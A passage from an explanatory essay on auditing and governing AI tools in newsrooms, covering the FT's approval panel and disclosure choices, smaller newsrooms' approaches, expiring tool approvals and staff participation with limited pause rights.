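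Staff who want to use AI in a new way submit the proposal to a panel, which decides whether to approve it and advises on how to introduce it and what to tell readers. The editor, Roula Khalaf, promised in 2023 to record all newsroom experiments in an internal register. Staff must review AI output "as if you created it yourself", and one manager described "kill switches" throughout the process. An auditor therefore has a list of tools to work from and a panel that can refuse one, but would still want to know how often the panel has refused and whether anyone has used a kill switch.

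Lohn and Simon identify nine factors that influence what the FT discloses to readers, including human oversight, the risk of error, audience expectations, commercial sensitivity and space on the page. The FT gives a stronger warning on AskFT, a chatbot that answers subscribers' questions without anyone checking each answer, than on the bullet points that summarise some articles. Some of the pressure to disclose comes from vendors, even though they usually limit what a newsroom can find out. Anthropic's terms required the notice on AskFT, and Google specified a logo and a paragraph in capital letters for translations.

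The FT also worries about disclosing too much. Some readers in its tests saw the AI features and assumed AI had written the article itself. Other reasons for limiting disclosure are more self-interested, such as the space a disclaimer takes from promotions. If the same panel weighs readers' interests against the look of the page, the auditor should ask for its reasons.

Two details show how such rules can fail. One manager guessed that at most a couple of hundred of the FT's 3,500 staff, or about 6%, had read its framework for responsible AI. The study is also inconsistent about whether anyone reviews the bullet-point summaries. According to a footnote, no FT journalist reviews them before publication, but a caption lists them as having human review. The FT was removing the human check from one reader-facing feature around that time, which might explain the discrepancy. Under Article 50,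 whether summaries on matters of public interest need a label now depends on whether someone reviews them. An auditor could find out in an afternoon by following 20 summaries through the publishing system.

### What smaller newsrooms can manage

Few newsrooms have the FT's resources. The Reuters Institute spoke to 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries and found three broad approaches. In some newsrooms, journalists use tools such as ChatGPT without a formal policy. Others start with written principles, a committee from several departments and human review of AI output. Some larger organisations, including the BBC, the Finnish broadcaster YLE and Czech Television, have staff dedicated to responsible AI.

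A dedicated team may lack time or authority on the news desk. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead this work at YLE, worried about asking middle managers to take on AI governance when they were already busy with daily work. The BBC's James Fletcher wants staff to handle most decisions themselves and go to a central team when they need help, as they do with other editorial risks. This approach should work well for risks that journalists recognise, but it is less suited to a tool whose mistakes look like good copy.

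Fletcher also points out that some faults are visible only across many outputs. An editor can learn little from one translation that uses "he", but a pattern across 10,000 translations may reveal a bias. A central team can look for such patterns, which would be a better use of its time than rechecking individual stories.

A small organisation can make testing part of the purchase when it buys a chatbot. Factchequeado, a small fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, negotiated regular automated tests with its chatbot vendor, an arrangement that larger newsrooms often lack. It also runs its own evaluations every fortnight. The negotiation was probably easier than it would be with a large technology company, because the vendor was the technology arm of Maldita, the Spanish fact-checker that helped to create Factchequeado.

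The regional site could get much of the benefit by making every approval of an AI tool expire after six months. To renew an approval, the managing editor would have to sign a page listing the tool's latest error rate, the unresolved findings and any change of model. A manager can ordinarily defeat an audit by failing to reply, but under this rule the tool would be shut off if she did nothing.

This would not stop her from signing without reading, and it would be a nuisance for harmless tools such as a spelling checker. The site could exempt tools that never affect published facts or handle confidential material. It would also need a plan for working without each tool, or she would feel obliged to renew.

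### Would taking part give staff any power?

An organisation might be more likely to act on an audit if the people who work with the audited tool helped to set its rules. Sorrentino and colleagues developed their proposal for "gradual voluntary participation" from interviews with ten people at one local European newsroom. They found what they call a perception gap, meaning that a newsroom can formally invite staff to take part without convincing them that they have any influence.

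These staff mostly wanted a say in what AI could do, who would decide and what would happen when something went wrong, rather than a role in designing software. Eight of the ten would take part only under certain conditions, often involving time or recognition. One thought giving feedback to technology companies was extra work that the newsroom should pay for. Another was interested in the discussions but saw everything beyond journalism as an add-on to the job.

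The proposal therefore lets people choose how much to do. One dimension is depth, from helping to define policy, through shaping procedures and designing tools, to building and maintaining shared systems. The other is scope, from one newsroom to several newsrooms, the whole industry and the public. A reporter could spend a lot of time improving the summary tool's instructions and none on national policy. Five principles apply throughout:

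- Staff get credit for taking part, but nobody forces them to.
- The newsroom regularly revisits the values behind its rules.
- Training deals with the decisions that journalists actually face.
- Journalists can always overrule the tool.
- Records show who decided what.

If taking part is voluntary, enthusiasts and determined opponents are more likely to come forward than a busy night editor. Giving people paid time for it would help. Six people meeting for two hours a month would take 144 hours a year, or a little under four weeks of one person's work. The site could also choose some of the six at random from different shifts, as long as they were free to decline.

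Sorrentino and colleagues sketch how a newsroom might use the proposal but have not tried it in one. They concede that it has no means of enforcement and no consequences for people who ignore what the group agreed, so it could be criticised as tokenism. In her "ladder of participation", Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation by how much power they gave people and classed consultation as a form of tokenism. The Nordic encyclopedia's editors were in this position because management could override the standard they wrote.

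The objection is strong when management has already bought the tool and lets staff decide only minor details. But if staff could veto everything, some would use the veto to protect jobs, even from an accurate tool, and nobody voting would represent the readers who might benefit from a good summary or translation.

A right to be consulted can be effective without a veto, as Politico's staff showed by enforcing their right to notice and bargaining. The regional site could give elected staff representatives a more limited version of this right. If an audit found a serious problem, they could pause the tool for up to two weeks while the managing editor replied in writing. She would still make the final decision in most cases, but the standards editor could stop the tool outright if it falsely accused someone of a crime or put a confidential source at risk.

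The site should publish each pause and its outcome for all staff to see. If the representatives have paused tools five times in two years and management has never changed a plan as a result, they will have good reason to call the process tokenistic and ask for a veto.
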